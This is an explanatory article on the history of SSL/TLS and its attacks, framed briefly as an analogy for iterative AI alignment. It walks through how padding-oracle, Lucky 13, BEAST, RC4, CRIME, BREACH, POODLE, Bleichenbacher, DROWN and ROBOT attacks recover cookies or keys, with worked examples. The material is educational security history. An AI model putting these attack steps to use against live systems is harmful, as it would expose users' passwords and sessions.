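# From SSL to TLS 1.3: what twenty years of attacks and repairs say about iterating on AI alignment

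## What is TLS, and how did it get from SSL to version 1.3?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between web browsers and websites, and between many other programs that communicate over the internet. Most people know it from the "https" at the start of a web address. The browser company Netscape released the first public version in the mid-1990s under the name Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, soon took over the protocol and renamed it TLS.

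TLS sits between an application and the network and protects the data that passes between them. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, lists three aims: authentication (the client knows which server it has reached), confidentiality (only the two endpoints can read the data) and integrity (nobody can change the data unnoticed). These should hold even when an attacker has complete control of the network.

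### A visit to a bank, without TLS

Suppose a customer opens her bank's website over a café's wireless network. Her messages pass through the café's router and then through other machines that neither she nor the bank controls. Without TLS, an eavesdropper at any of those points can read her password and balance. The eavesdropper can also copy her cookie, a short string that the bank's server issues after she logs in and that her browser sends with every later request. Anyone who has the cookie can act as the customer until it expires.

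A man-in-the-middle attacker can alter, drop and inject messages as well as read them. They could change the account number in a payment order, or answer in the bank's place with a copy of its login page. Encryption alone would not help against the copied page, because the customer would have an encrypted connection to the attacker. TLS therefore has to establish who is at the other end before it protects anything.

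### The handshake

TLS has two parts. The handshake is the opening exchange, in which the client and server agree on algorithms, authenticate the server and set up shared keys. The record protocol then uses those keys to protect the data. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) specifies the version described below. Earlier TLS versions have much the same logical structure, according to *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018), a doctoral thesis that combines attacks on the old versions with an analysis of version 1.3.

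Fast encryption is symmetric, meaning that both sides use the same secret key, but the browser and the bank don't share a key when they first connect. Public-key encryption solves this by giving the bank a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt it. Public-key operations are slow, so TLS uses them only to set up session keys, which are symmetric keys used for a single connection.

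The browser first sends a message called ClientHello, which contains the newest TLS version it supports, a 32-byte random value and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named combination of algorithms. One example is TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA, which every standard TLS 1.2 implementation had to support. It uses RSA (a public-key algorithm) to exchange keys, AES with a 128-bit key in CBC mode to encrypt the data, and the hash function SHA-1 to check the data's integrity. A hash function condenses any amount of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and a good one makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

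The server answers with ServerHello, which contains its choice of version and cipher suite and a random value of its own. Both hello messages travel unencrypted because no keys exist yet, so an attacker on the path can rewrite them, for example by deleting every strong cipher suite from the browser's list. A downgrade attack like this pushes two parties onto a weaker version or algorithm than the best both support, and the handshake cannot detect it until its last step.

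Next the server sends its certificate, a file that ties the bank's name to the bank's public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims, has signed it. Signing reverses the roles of the two keys, so the signer uses a private key and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Browsers come with the public keys of certain authorities installed, which they use to check a chain of signatures down to the bank's certificate. The certificate is public, so an attacker can copy it, but can't use it to impersonate the bank without the bank's private key.

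The next step depends on the cipher suite. With RSA key exchange, the browser generates a 48-byte "premaster secret" (two bytes of version number and 46 random bytes), encrypts it with the bank's public key and sends it in a message called ClientKeyExchange. Only the bank can decrypt the secret and so complete the handshake.

The alternative is ephemeral Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The server chooses a large prime p, a number g and a secret number x, and sends p, g and g^x mod p in a ServerKeyExchange message. It signs these together with the two random values from the hello messages, so an attacker can't substitute other numbers or replay an old message. The browser picks its own secret y and returns g^y mod p. Each side can now compute g^(xy) mod p, which becomes the premaster secret. An eavesdropper sees g^x mod p and g^y mod p, but if p is large enough, there is no known practical way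 to compute g^(xy) mod p from them with an ordinary computer.

The choice matters most if someone records the bank's encrypted traffic for a decade and then steals its private key. With RSA key exchange, the thief can decrypt every recorded premaster secret and read all the traffic. With ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, the stolen key can't decrypt the recordings, because the bank used it only for signing and both sides discarded x and y. This property is called forward secrecy. TLS 1.2 allowed cipher suites with and without forward secrecy, and the one it required implementations to support lacked it.

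Both sides then turn the premaster secret into a 48-byte master secret, using a pseudorandom function (PRF) built from a hash function:

master secret = PRF(premaster secret, "master secret", client random + server random)

The "+" joins the two values end to end. Applying the same function again expands the master secret into the session keys, with separate keys for each direction of traffic.

Finally, each side sends a short ChangeCipherSpec signal to announce that it is switching to the new keys, then a Finished message, the first that the new keys protect. Finished contains a check value, 12 bytes long by default, which the sender computes from the master secret and a hash of all the handshake messages so far. If an attacker has deleted cipher suites from the ClientHello, the browser and the server will have hashed different messages, so the values will not match and the connection will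 fail. But an attacker who can work out the master secret while the handshake is still running can forge Finished as well.

The whole exchange takes two round trips between browser and server before any application data can flow. TLS 1.2 also has a shorter form, session resumption, in which the two sides derive new session keys from an earlier master secret and new random values. Renegotiation is another full handshake inside an open connection. A server might request it when the customer reaches a page that needs stronger authentication. The server can also ask for a client certificate, though banks mostly rely on passwords.

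### The record protocol

Once the keys are in place, the record protocol cuts the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and protects each one separately. In most TLS 1.2 cipher suites, it first computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on the message and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid one. The MAC also covers a sequence number, so the check fails if an attacker drops, repeats or reorders records.

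Encryption comes next. A stream cipher such as RC4 expands the key into a long stream of random-looking bytes and combines it with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that flips a bit of the data wherever the stream has a 1. A block cipher such as AES encrypts blocks of fixed size, 16 bytes in the case of AES. To handle longer messages, TLS ran block ciphers in CBC mode (cipher block chaining), which XORs each block of plaintext with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

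C(i) = E(P(i) XOR C(i−1))

P stands for plaintext, C for ciphertext and E for encryption with the session key. The first block has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value. Decryption computes P(i) = D(C(i)) XOR C(i−1), so someone who flips a bit in one ciphertext block also flips the bit at the same position in the next plaintext block.

CBC mode also needs a whole number of blocks, so the sender usually has to pad the data. In Dierks and Rescorla's example, the blocks are 8 bytes long, and the data (61 bytes), the MAC (20) and the padding length field (1) total 82 bytes. The sender adds six bytes of padding, each with the value 6, to reach 88, the next multiple of eight. The receiver decrypts the record, checks and strips the padding, and checks the MAC. The MAC does not cover the padding because the sender computes it before adding the padding, and much of the attack literature starts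 from that detail.

TLS 1.2 added the option of authenticated encryption (AEAD), which protects secrecy and integrity in one operation. The receiver gets either the plaintext or a single error, with no separate padding step to go wrong. Whichever cipher is in use, an eavesdropper can still see the type and length of every TLS 1.2 record.

### Six versions

Netscape never published SSL 1.0. *SoK*, Meyer and Schwenk's survey of attacks on the protocol, dates SSL 2.0 to 1994, while van der Merwe dates the first release to 1995.

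| Version | Date | Why it was made |
|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1994 or 1995 | Netscape needed a way to secure web traffic |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | In SSL 2.0 an attacker could edit the list of cipher suites without detection |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | The IETF turned Netscape's protocol into an open standard |
| TLS 1.1 | April 2006 | Attackers could predict the starting value for CBC mode |
| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 were ageing, and the older versions had no AEAD |
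| TLS 1.3 | August 2018, revised July 2026 | Attacks on the older versions had piled up, and the handshake was slow |

SSL 3.0 introduced the check on the handshake transcript. Meyer and Schwenk point out that it could not protect a connection that an attacker had pushed back to SSL 2.0, which had no such check. TLS 1.0 stayed so close to SSL 3.0 that its internal version number is 3.1. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006) replaced it seven years later. Until then, each new record had taken its CBC starting value from the last encrypted block of the previous record, which anyone watching the connection had already seen. Version 1.1 gave every record a fresh, unpredictable starting value.

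The protocol changed more often than the table shows, because the IETF also amended versions between releases. The IETF's index lists twelve later documents that update Dierks and Rescorla's TLS 1.2 standard. The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and published it ten years after TLS 1.2, as Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018), or RFC 8446. (RFC stands for Request for Comments, the IETF's name for its numbered documents.) RFC 9846, the revision of July 2026, describes itself as a "minor update" and keeps the version number.

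### Who has to act when TLS needs a repair

A change to the TLS standard fixes a flaw only once software makers and server operators adopt it. The IETF's TLS working group writes the standard, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), the announcement of the latest revision. Programmers then have to implement it in browsers and in libraries such as OpenSSL, which supply TLS to server programs. After that, the people who run the servers, at banks, hosting companies or universities, have to install the new software and switch off the old options.

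All three groups helped reduce the use of the RC4 cipher. After researchers showed how to recover passwords and cookies from RC4-encrypted traffic, the IETF deprecated the cipher in 2015 and the major browser makers decided to disable it. Van der Merwe reports that its use fell quickly. Old versions of the protocol were harder to phase out, and TLS 1.0 and 1.1 were still in use alongside 1.2 when she finished her thesis in 2018.

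The order can vary. OpenSSL dealt with the predictable starting values by sending an empty record ahead of each message, which worked without a new protocol version. Software already in use can also obstruct a repair. The TLS 1.2 specification requires a server that receives an offer of a newer version to reply with the newest one it supports, but Dierks and Rescorla knew of TLS 1.0 servers that closed the connection instead. To the customer, her new browser seems to have broken the bank's website, and the browser maker has to work around a fault in a server it does not control.

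For most of these two decades, TLS improved only after it failed. Researchers announced an attack, and the working group either patched the standard or changed the next version. For TLS 1.3, the group asked researchers to look for flaws before release. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, disagree about whether similar deployment, failure and repair will be enough for AI. TLS is a long, well-documented case of that method. Does its improvement show that repair is enough, or only that people could survive these particular failures?

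## How did attackers read encrypted traffic, and why did the first patches fail?

Between 2002 and 2014, researchers found that attackers could often read TLS-encrypted data without breaking the cipher. An attacker could work out the contents of a record from which error a server returned, how quickly it answered, or how long the encrypted data was. Attackers usually targeted the login cookie.

Cookies are a good target because the browser sends them with every request to the bank, even requests that a script on an unrelated page triggers. The script can't read the cookie, but it can make the browser send it thousands of times, and it can choose some of the text around it. The attacker in the café can insert such a script into any unencrypted page the customer opens, then watch the encrypted requests.

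### Padding oracles

In CBC mode, the MAC doesn't cover the padding, so the receiver has to remove the padding before it can check whether anyone has tampered with the record. In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed how to exploit this order to decrypt messages. His attack needs a padding oracle, which is any difference in a server's behaviour that reveals whether decrypted data had correct padding.

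Since the padding bytes all repeat the value of the length byte, a correctly padded record can end in 0, in 1 1, in 2 2 2 and so on. Suppose the attacker has recorded a 16-byte ciphertext block C and wants its plaintext. They make up a block R, place it in front of C, and send the pair to the server as the end of a record. The server decrypts the last block to D(C) XOR R. The attacker doesn't know D(C), but it is the same on every try, and they control R.

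The attacker starts with the last byte of R and tries all 256 possible values. One of them makes the decrypted block end in 0, which is valid padding, and the server's reaction reveals this. (Occasionally another value produces longer valid padding, such as 1 1, which an extra test can rule out.) Two bytes XOR to 0 only if they are equal, so the value that worked is the last byte of D(C). The attacker then XORs it with the last byte of the ciphertext block that originally came before C to get the last byte of C's plaintext. For example, if the two bytes are 01011010 and 01101011, the result is 00110001, the code for the digit "1".

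For the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of R so that the decrypted block ends in 1, then varies the preceding byte of R until the server accepts the padding 1 1. The whole block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, and 2,048 on average by Vaudenay's formula. Guessing all 16 bytes at once would mean searching 2^128 possibilities.

TLS servers were hard to use as oracles, though, because a server that found bad padding closed the connection and threw away the keys. The attacker could make only one wrong guess per connection. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle" and put the chance of decrypting the last byte of a block at 1 in 256. TLS 1.0 had separate error codes for bad padding and a bad MAC, but it sent them encrypted, so an eavesdropper couldn't read them.

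The first patch sent the same error code in both cases. A year later, Canvel and colleagues defeated it by timing the server. OpenSSL skipped the MAC check when the padding was wrong, so its error message came back sooner, as AlFardan and Paterson recount in *Lucky Thirteen* (2013). To get around the closed connections, Canvel and colleagues attacked text that a program sends in the same position every time it connects, such as a password, and spread their guesses over many connections.

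TLS 1.1 added a second patch, in which servers check the MAC whether or not the padding is valid. But if the padding is invalid, the server can't tell where the message ends and the MAC begins, so the standard's advice was to assume there was no padding. That makes the message slightly longer than it would be with valid padding, which means the MAC can take longer to compute. Dierks and Rescorla knew this when they wrote the standard, but accepted the remaining timing difference because it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". They kept the advice in TLS 1.2.

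### Lucky 13

Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, exploited it in 2013. Their attack depends on how hash functions such as SHA-1 split data into 64-byte chunks. These functions add at least nine bytes of their own at the end, so 55 bytes of data fit into one chunk and 56 need two. TLS puts a 13-byte header in front of the message before computing the MAC, which gave the attack its name, Lucky Thirteen.

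Take a record that decrypts to 64 bytes, of which the MAC occupies 20:

| End of the decrypted record | Message | Message plus 13-byte header | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid padding | 44 bytes | 57 bytes | 2 |
| One byte of valid padding | 43 bytes | 56 bytes | 2 |
| Two bytes of valid padding | 42 bytes | 55 bytes | 1 |

The server therefore answers about a microsecond sooner when the record ends in at least two bytes of valid padding. An attacker has to search through the 65,536 possible values of the last two bytes and time each one repeatedly, because network delays vary by far more than a microsecond.

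AlFardan and Paterson needed about 2^23 (8.4 million) connections to recover one block from OpenSSL, and they had to be on the same local network as the target. A script in the victim's browser could reduce the number of connections needed by positioning the cookie so that only one byte of the block was unknown, and it could open the connections automatically. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this would take 2^13 (8,192) connections for each byte of a cookie in a common text encoding. The attack was fully practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS for uses such as calls and games, because DTLS connections can continue after a bad record. Matthew Green's blog post *Attack of the week* (2013) called it borderline practical for DTLS and more theoretical for ordinary TLS. AlFardan and Paterson gave the public a similar assessment, saying the attack was not a significant danger to ordinary users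 in its current form.

Two years earlier, Paterson and two other colleagues had published a proof that this way of combining a MAC, padding and CBC encryption was secure if an attacker can't tell why decryption failed. The proof was still valid, but it did not describe the software that people were using. None of the implementations that AlFardan and Paterson examined handled decryption completely correctly, not even those that followed the standard's advice.

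Adding a random delay before each error message doesn't remove the timing signal, because an attacker can average the delays out by taking more measurements. OpenSSL used constant-time code instead. Adam Langley, who worked on the repair, explained it in *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) on his blog, ImperialViolet. The processor has to execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses whatever the padding is. The padding can change the number of chunks by up to six, so the code computes a hash at each place where the message might end and keeps the right one without branching on which one it is.

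Langley sent an early version to AlFardan and Paterson, who found that it still leaked. He measured 18,020 processor cycles to reject a record with a lot of padding and 18,004 for one with little. The cause was a single division, which takes Intel chips longer for some numbers than for others. He thought the gap was probably too small to exploit, but he fixed it anyway, because programmers had twice thought they had solved the problem.

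The full repair added about 500 lines to OpenSSL, according to *Pseudo Constant Time Implementations of TLS Are Only Pseudo Secure* (Ronen, Paterson and Shamir, 2018). It also introduced a new vulnerability, because the programmers did not properly patch OpenSSL's separate code for processors with built-in AES support. This enabled an attack worse than Lucky 13.

Several other libraries chose shorter repairs that made good and bad padding take roughly the same time to process. Amazon's s2n did this by adding dummy computations. It also waited for up to 10 seconds after any error, according to the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Ronen and colleagues defeated the repairs in s2n and three other libraries without timing the reply. They assumed an attacker who runs a program on the same physical processor as the server, which can happen when customers of a cloud company share hardware.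 Programs on one processor also share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker fills the cache with their own data and then checks which parts the server's code has pushed out. This shows them which memory the server used, and therefore something about the padding, even if the server delays its reply.

They also found simpler mistakes. All four libraries used wrong constants with the hash function SHA-384, and in three of them the bugs let an attacker work over the network, without sharing a processor with the target. The faulty code in s2n had passed formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets its specification.

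### BEAST

In 2011, the security researchers Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo announced BEAST (Browser Exploit Against SSL/TLS). It exploited the way a browser encrypts, rather than the way a server decrypts, as padding oracles do. BEAST relied on the predictable starting value in TLS 1.0, a flaw cryptographers had described years earlier.

Suppose the attacker has recorded a block C(i) and wants to test a guess G for its contents. They have also seen the block before it, C(i−1), and they can see the value V from which the next record will start. They get the browser to encrypt the block G XOR C(i−1) XOR V. The browser XORs this with V, as CBC mode requires, and the two copies of V cancel out:

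E(G XOR C(i−1) XOR V XOR V) = E(G XOR C(i−1))

The original block was C(i) = E(P(i) XOR C(i−1)), where P(i) is its plaintext. If the new block on the network matches C(i), the guess was right. If the starting value V were unpredictable, the attacker wouldn't know what value to cancel.

A block with 2^128 possible values has too many to test, so Duong and Rizzo guessed the cookie one character at a time. A script requests a web address whose length shifts the cookie along until a block contains "ookie: session=" and then the first secret character. The attacker knows the first 15 characters of that block and needs at most 256 guesses for the last one. The script then shortens the address by one character, so that the block ends with the character just found and the next unknown one. Repeating this for a 16-character cookie takes at most 4,096 guesses.

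The script also had to insert its own text into an open connection. Browsers' same-origin policy stops a script from one site interfering with another site's traffic, so BEAST needed a separate browser flaw to get past it.

TLS 1.1 had removed the cause of BEAST in 2006, but most browsers and servers still ran TLS 1.0. Browser makers could protect TLS 1.0 users by sending a dummy record before each real message. The attacker can't predict the dummy record's MAC, so they also can't predict its last encrypted block, which is used to start encrypting the next record. The patch held up well and required no server changes. Mozilla's *Security/Server Side TLS*, a guide for server operators, later described BEAST as mitigated in TLS 1.1 and difficult to carry out even in TLS 1.0. But many operators had already chosen a different defence.

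### The switch to RC4

They moved their servers to RC4. RC4 is a stream cipher with no blocks, starting values or padding, so neither BEAST nor Lucky 13 works against it. Langley still recommended it as a workaround for Lucky 13 in February 2013, alongside the proper patches. He also warned that RC4 might become a monoculture if people relied on it instead of installing the patches. AlFardan and Paterson called it a temporary measure at best, because RC4 had serious weaknesses.

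RC4 encrypts data by XORing it with a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bytes. In a good keystream, each of the 256 possible byte values turns up equally often at every position, and a departure from this is called a bias. The best-known example in RC4 is the second keystream byte, which is 0 for about one key in 128 instead of one in 256. XORing a byte with 0 doesn't change it, so for those keys the second encrypted byte is the same as the second byte of the message.

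One encrypted message doesn't help, because the attacker can't tell whether it is one of those cases. But if the browser sends the same message over 65,536 connections, each with a new key, the true second byte will appear in that position of the ciphertext about 512 times, and every other value about 255 times. The attacker can identify the byte by counting, without finding a key or altering any traffic.

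Real secrets come later in the stream, where the biases are much weaker and an attacker needs far more encrypted copies. *On the Security of RC4 in TLS and WPA* (AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2013) presented such attacks five months after Lucky 13. The attacks needed about 17 billion (2^34) encryptions of a cookie. On their website, the researchers said the most effective countermeasure was to stop using RC4 in TLS.

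Two years later, Garman, Paterson and Van der Merwe, in *Attacks Only Get Better* (2015), recovered passwords with good success rates from 2^26 (67 million) encryptions, 256 times fewer than the 2013 attack needed. Some of the gain came from the choice of target, because the attack could favour popular passwords, which doesn't work for a random cookie. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Exploit RC4 Flaws in NOMORE Attacks Against Real Devices* (2015), the 2013 attack took over 2,000 hours and the password attack between 312 and 776. A third attack, also from 2015, recovered a cookie with only 75 hours of traffic, so better statistics had clearly helped too.

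Garman and colleagues noted that RC4 still protected about 30% of TLS traffic that year. Mozilla reversed the old advice and told operators to prefer AES, because browsers and servers had defences against BEAST but none against the RC4 attacks. Switching to RC4 had protected users against BEAST but exposed them to attacks that improved every year. The AEAD cipher suites in TLS 1.2 would have avoided both problems, but in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported that version.

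### CRIME and BREACH

In 2012, Duong and Rizzo announced another attack, CRIME (Compression Ratio Info-leak Made Easy), which works with any cipher. TLS let the two sides compress data before encrypting it. Compression saves space by replacing repeated text with a short reference to the earlier copy. Encryption hides the text but not its length, so an eavesdropper can see how well it compressed.

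Suppose the customer's cookie is "session=7f3a", and a script makes her browser request an address that contains "session=" followed by a guess. Assume that a reference to earlier text takes 3 bytes. The cookie comes after the address in the request, and compresses like this:

| Guess in the address | The cookie after compression | Length |
|---|---|---|
| session=1 | reference to "session=", then 7f3a | 3 + 4 = 7 bytes |
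| session=2 | reference to "session=", then 7f3a | 3 + 4 = 7 bytes |
| session=7 | reference to "session=7", then f3a | 3 + 3 = 6 bytes |

The correct guess makes the request one byte shorter. The attacker then knows the first character and tries "session=70", "session=71" and so on. If each character has 16 possible values, as here, a 32-character cookie takes at most 512 guesses instead of 16^32. In practice the difference can be less than a byte, and block ciphers round the length up to a whole number of blocks, so real attacks need extra requests to make the difference visible.

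Browser makers and server operators responded by switching off TLS compression, which removed the flaw from TLS and stopped CRIME. But websites also compress their pages before handing them to TLS, to make them load faster. BREACH, which another group of researchers presented in 2013, uses the same trick on the server's compressed reply.

The attack needs a page that contains a secret and also repeats something from the request. Many search pages, for example, repeat the search term above the results. The secret could be an anti-forgery token, a random string that a website puts in its forms to recognise requests from its own pages. The attacker's script searches for one guess after another and measures the length of each encrypted reply, which is shortest when the guess matches the start of the token.

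TLS can't fix this, because it receives the page already compressed, with nothing marking which parts are secret. Website operators have to fix it, for example by masking the token with a new random value on every page or by not compressing pages that contain secrets. That means changing a very large number of websites one at a time, whereas a few browser makers could stop CRIME for most people with a software update.

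### POODLE

POODLE (Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption), an attack that Google researchers published in 2014, combined a flaw in SSL 3.0 with the browser practice of retrying failed connections with older protocol versions. By then SSL 3.0 was 18 years old, and nearly all browsers and servers supported a newer protocol.

In SSL 3.0, the last byte of the padding gives the number of padding bytes before it. Those bytes can have any value, so the server can't check them. A script can adjust the length of a request until the final 16-byte block is all padding, with a last byte of 15. The attacker then intercepts the record and replaces the final block with a copy of C(i), the block that contains part of the cookie. The server decrypts the copy to a scrambled block and checks only its last byte.

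If that byte happens to be 15, the server discards the block as padding, finds that the MAC on the rest is correct and accepts the record. Otherwise it closes the connection. The byte is 15 about once in 256 tries, because every connection has new keys. When the server does accept the record, the attacker can calculate the last byte of the secret block from ciphertext they have already seen, where C(n−1) is the block before the final one:

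last byte of P(i) = 15 XOR last byte of C(n−1) XOR last byte of C(i−1)

The script then moves the cookie by one position and starts again. Reading a 16-character cookie takes 4,096 requests on average. The attacker only has to see whether the connection stays open, and doesn't need to measure timing differences of microseconds.

This mattered mainly because an attacker could force browsers to use SSL 3.0 even with servers that supported newer versions. To cope with the old servers that closed the connection on newer versions, browser makers had added version fallback. If a connection failed, the browser tried again with an older version, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary. A browser can't tell a faulty server from an attacker who drops its messages, so the attacker in the café could block the first few attempts and push an up-to-date browser and server onto SSL 3.0. The Finished check at the end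 of the handshake couldn't catch this, because the last attempt was a complete and unaltered SSL 3.0 handshake.

One patch for the fallback has the browser add a special value to its list of cipher suites when it retries with an older version. A server that supports a newer version refuses the connection if it receives that value. This protects users only if both the browser and the server have the patch. The other response was to switch off SSL 3.0, which also removed its flawed padding. However, two months after POODLE, researchers found that some TLS products still processed padding the way SSL 3.0 did, so the same attack worked on them without a downgrade. AlFardan and Paterson had pointed out in 2013 that TLS 1.0 didn't require servers to check the padding bytes when decrypting.

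### Blocking an attack or removing its cause

The padding attacks from 2002 to 2018 all depended on servers that processed padding before they knew whether the record was genuine. In his original paper, Vaudenay had already proposed that the sender pad the message first, then authenticate and encrypt the padded version, so that the receiver could reject a forged record without looking at its padding. He also described fixes that sound reasonable but fail, such as encrypting everything twice in CBC mode. *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) extended his attack to other kinds of padding and recommended authenticated encryption.

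The designers of TLS 1.1 kept the old order, which was compatible with existing software, and tried to hide its effects. This is much harder than using authenticated encryption, which needs one check in the right place. Hiding the effects means finding every way a server's behaviour might depend on the padding, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The error codes, the skipped MAC check, the number of hash chunks and the shared cache were each a separate discovery. Each library's developers also had to do this work themselves.

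Some repairs worked. The finished OpenSSL code withstood the cache attacks that defeated the four libraries with shorter repairs, and Ronen and colleagues concluded that nothing less thorough was enough. The dummy record, a small patch, worked against BEAST. But removing a cause in one place did not always remove it everywhere. Switching off compression in TLS left compressed web pages exposed, and dropping CBC mode for RC4 replaced one weak design with another.

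Authenticated encryption eventually spread. Ronen and colleagues credit Lucky 13 and the RC4 attacks with pushing developers to adopt TLS 1.2, and by 2018 more than 80% of connections used AES-GCM, its most popular AEAD cipher. More than 10% still used CBC mode with the MAC computed before encryption. When Ronen and colleagues reported their attacks, wolfSSL switched to fully constant-time code, and Amazon's team planned to do the same. The GnuTLS team settled for another approximate repair and recommended a little-used TLS extension that computes the MAC after encryption.

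## How did attackers subvert the handshake?

The attacks in the previous section recovered a cookie or a password a few characters at a time. An attacker who defeats the handshake may get the session keys, and with them everything the browser and the server exchange, or may convince the server that the attacker's messages came from someone else.

Some of the flaws that attackers exploited were in the TLS standard, so even software that followed it correctly was vulnerable, and fixing them required changing the standard. Others were bugs in particular programs, which their developers could patch. The rest were in server settings, such as obsolete options that operators had left switched on. Several attacks needed a combination of these flaws.

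### Bleichenbacher's attack

In RSA key exchange, the browser encrypts the premaster secret with the bank's public key. Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) showed how to decrypt a recorded premaster secret by sending the server altered copies of the ciphertext. This was a padding oracle attack, published four years before Vaudenay's attack on CBC mode.

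An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e. To encrypt a message, the browser treats it as a large number m and computes c = m^e mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. If someone multiplies c by s^e, the result decrypts to a multiple of the original message:

c × s^e = (m × s)^e mod n

The attacker can choose any s, so they can make the server decrypt any multiple of the secret without knowing the secret.

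Before encrypting the premaster secret, the browser padded it using the PKCS #1 version 1.5 standard. With a 1024-bit key, the padded message consisted of 128 bytes, which were a 0, a 2, 77 random non-zero bytes, another 0 and the 48 bytes of the secret. If the decrypted message didn't have this format, an SSL 3.0 server typically sent an error message and closed the connection. Otherwise it continued the handshake. The attacker couldn't complete the handshake without knowing the secret, but could already tell from the server's response whether the decrypted message had the right format.

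Numbers that start with the bytes 0 and 2 all lie in one narrow range. Whenever the server accepts a multiplier s, the attacker learns that m × s mod n is in that range, which rules out most values of m. Suppose n is only 1,000, correctly formatted messages are the numbers from 200 to 299, and the secret is 237. The attacker tries s = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The server first accepts s = 18, because 18 × 237 = 4,266, which leaves a remainder of 266 when divided by 1,000. Of the 100 possible secrets, only 11 pass this test (234 to 238 and 289 to 294). The server next accepts s = 22, and only 237 and 238 pass both tests.

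With a real key, only about one number in 65,536 starts with the right two bytes, so most attempts fail. Once the attacker has narrowed the secret down to a single range, they can choose multipliers that are much more likely to work, and each success cuts the range roughly in half. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about a million (2^20) messages against a 1024-bit key, though the number varied widely with the details of the software.

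The attacker can then compute the session keys and read the whole recorded connection. They can also use the server to perform private-key operations, including signing messages in the bank's name, without learning its private key.

The designers of TLS responded by hiding the result of the format check. If the format is wrong, the server generates a random premaster secret and continues. The handshake then fails at the Finished message, just as it does when the format is right, because the attacker doesn't know the secret in either case.

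In 1998, version 2.0 of PKCS #1 introduced a safer encoding called OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding). With OAEP, an altered ciphertext almost never decrypts to a valid message. In the TLS 1.2 standard, Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged that OAEP resisted Bleichenbacher's attack better, but they kept the old encoding for compatibility with earlier versions. They added that no variant of the attack was known to work if servers followed the instructions. OAEP would still have required careful programming, because a server that reveals which step of the decryption failed is open to an even faster attack.

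### DROWN

In 2016, researchers found a way to use the countermeasure itself as an oracle. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, attacked modern TLS connections with the help of servers that still accepted SSL 2.0. (DROWN stands for Decrypting RSA using Obsolete and Weakened eNcryption.)

An SSL 2.0 server sends an encrypted reply as soon as it receives the client's encrypted key, before the client has shown that it knows the key. In the weakest cipher suites, only five bytes of that key are secret. An attacker can therefore find the key used to encrypt any such reply by trying all 2^40 possibilities.

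To test an altered ciphertext, the attacker sends it twice. If the format is right, the server decrypts it to the same key both times. If the format is wrong, the server follows the countermeasure and generates a new random key each time, so two different keys mean the format was wrong.

The attacker still has to convert a 48-byte TLS premaster secret into something that an SSL 2.0 server accepts, which works for only about one in 1,000 recorded connections. Decrypting one connection can be enough, because it may contain a password or a cookie. The full attack on a 2048-bit key took 1,000 recorded TLS handshakes, 40,000 connections to the SSL 2.0 server and about 2^50 trial encryptions. Aviram and colleagues decrypted a TLS 1.2 handshake this way in under eight hours, on computers rented for $440.

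This attack works if any machine with the same RSA key as the bank's website, such as the bank's mail server, accepts SSL 2.0. The customer's browser never uses SSL 2.0, and the website itself doesn't have to support it. This is why 33% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, although only 17% supported SSL 2.0 themselves.

Bugs in OpenSSL made the problem worse. In 2010, its developers tried to disable SSL 2.0 by default. They removed the SSL 2.0 cipher suites from the list a server offers but left the rest of the SSL 2.0 code in place, and a client could still select a cipher suite that wasn't on the list.

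Another bug let the client send part of the key unencrypted even when the cipher suite required the whole key to be secret. An attacker could supply 15 bytes of a 16-byte key, find the remaining byte by trying 256 values, then supply 14 bytes and find the next one. The attack took less than a minute on one ordinary computer, which was fast enough to break a connection during the handshake, even if the server preferred cipher suites with forward secrecy. The bug had been in OpenSSL since at least 1998. In March 2015, a programmer removed it by accident while fixing something else, but 26% of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable to the fast attack when Aviram and colleagues scanned the internet.

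DROWN therefore needed several repairs. OpenSSL's developers could fix the bugs, but nobody was going to redesign SSL 2.0, so operators had to disable it on every machine that shared a key with a TLS server. The OpenSSL team eventually made it impossible to configure a server that was vulnerable to the attack.

### ROBOT and Marvin

A year later, *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2017) showed that many servers had never applied the 1998 countermeasure properly. Almost a third of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable, among them Facebook and PayPal. The faulty products came from at least eight vendors and open-source projects, including Cisco, Citrix and F5. Böck and colleagues demonstrated the attack by signing a message as Facebook without having the private key of its certificate.

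The TLS 1.2 specification had contained the correct instructions for nine years, so each vendor had to fix its own software. Böck and colleagues did not expect these fixes to be enough, and recommended that TLS stop using RSA encryption for key exchange.

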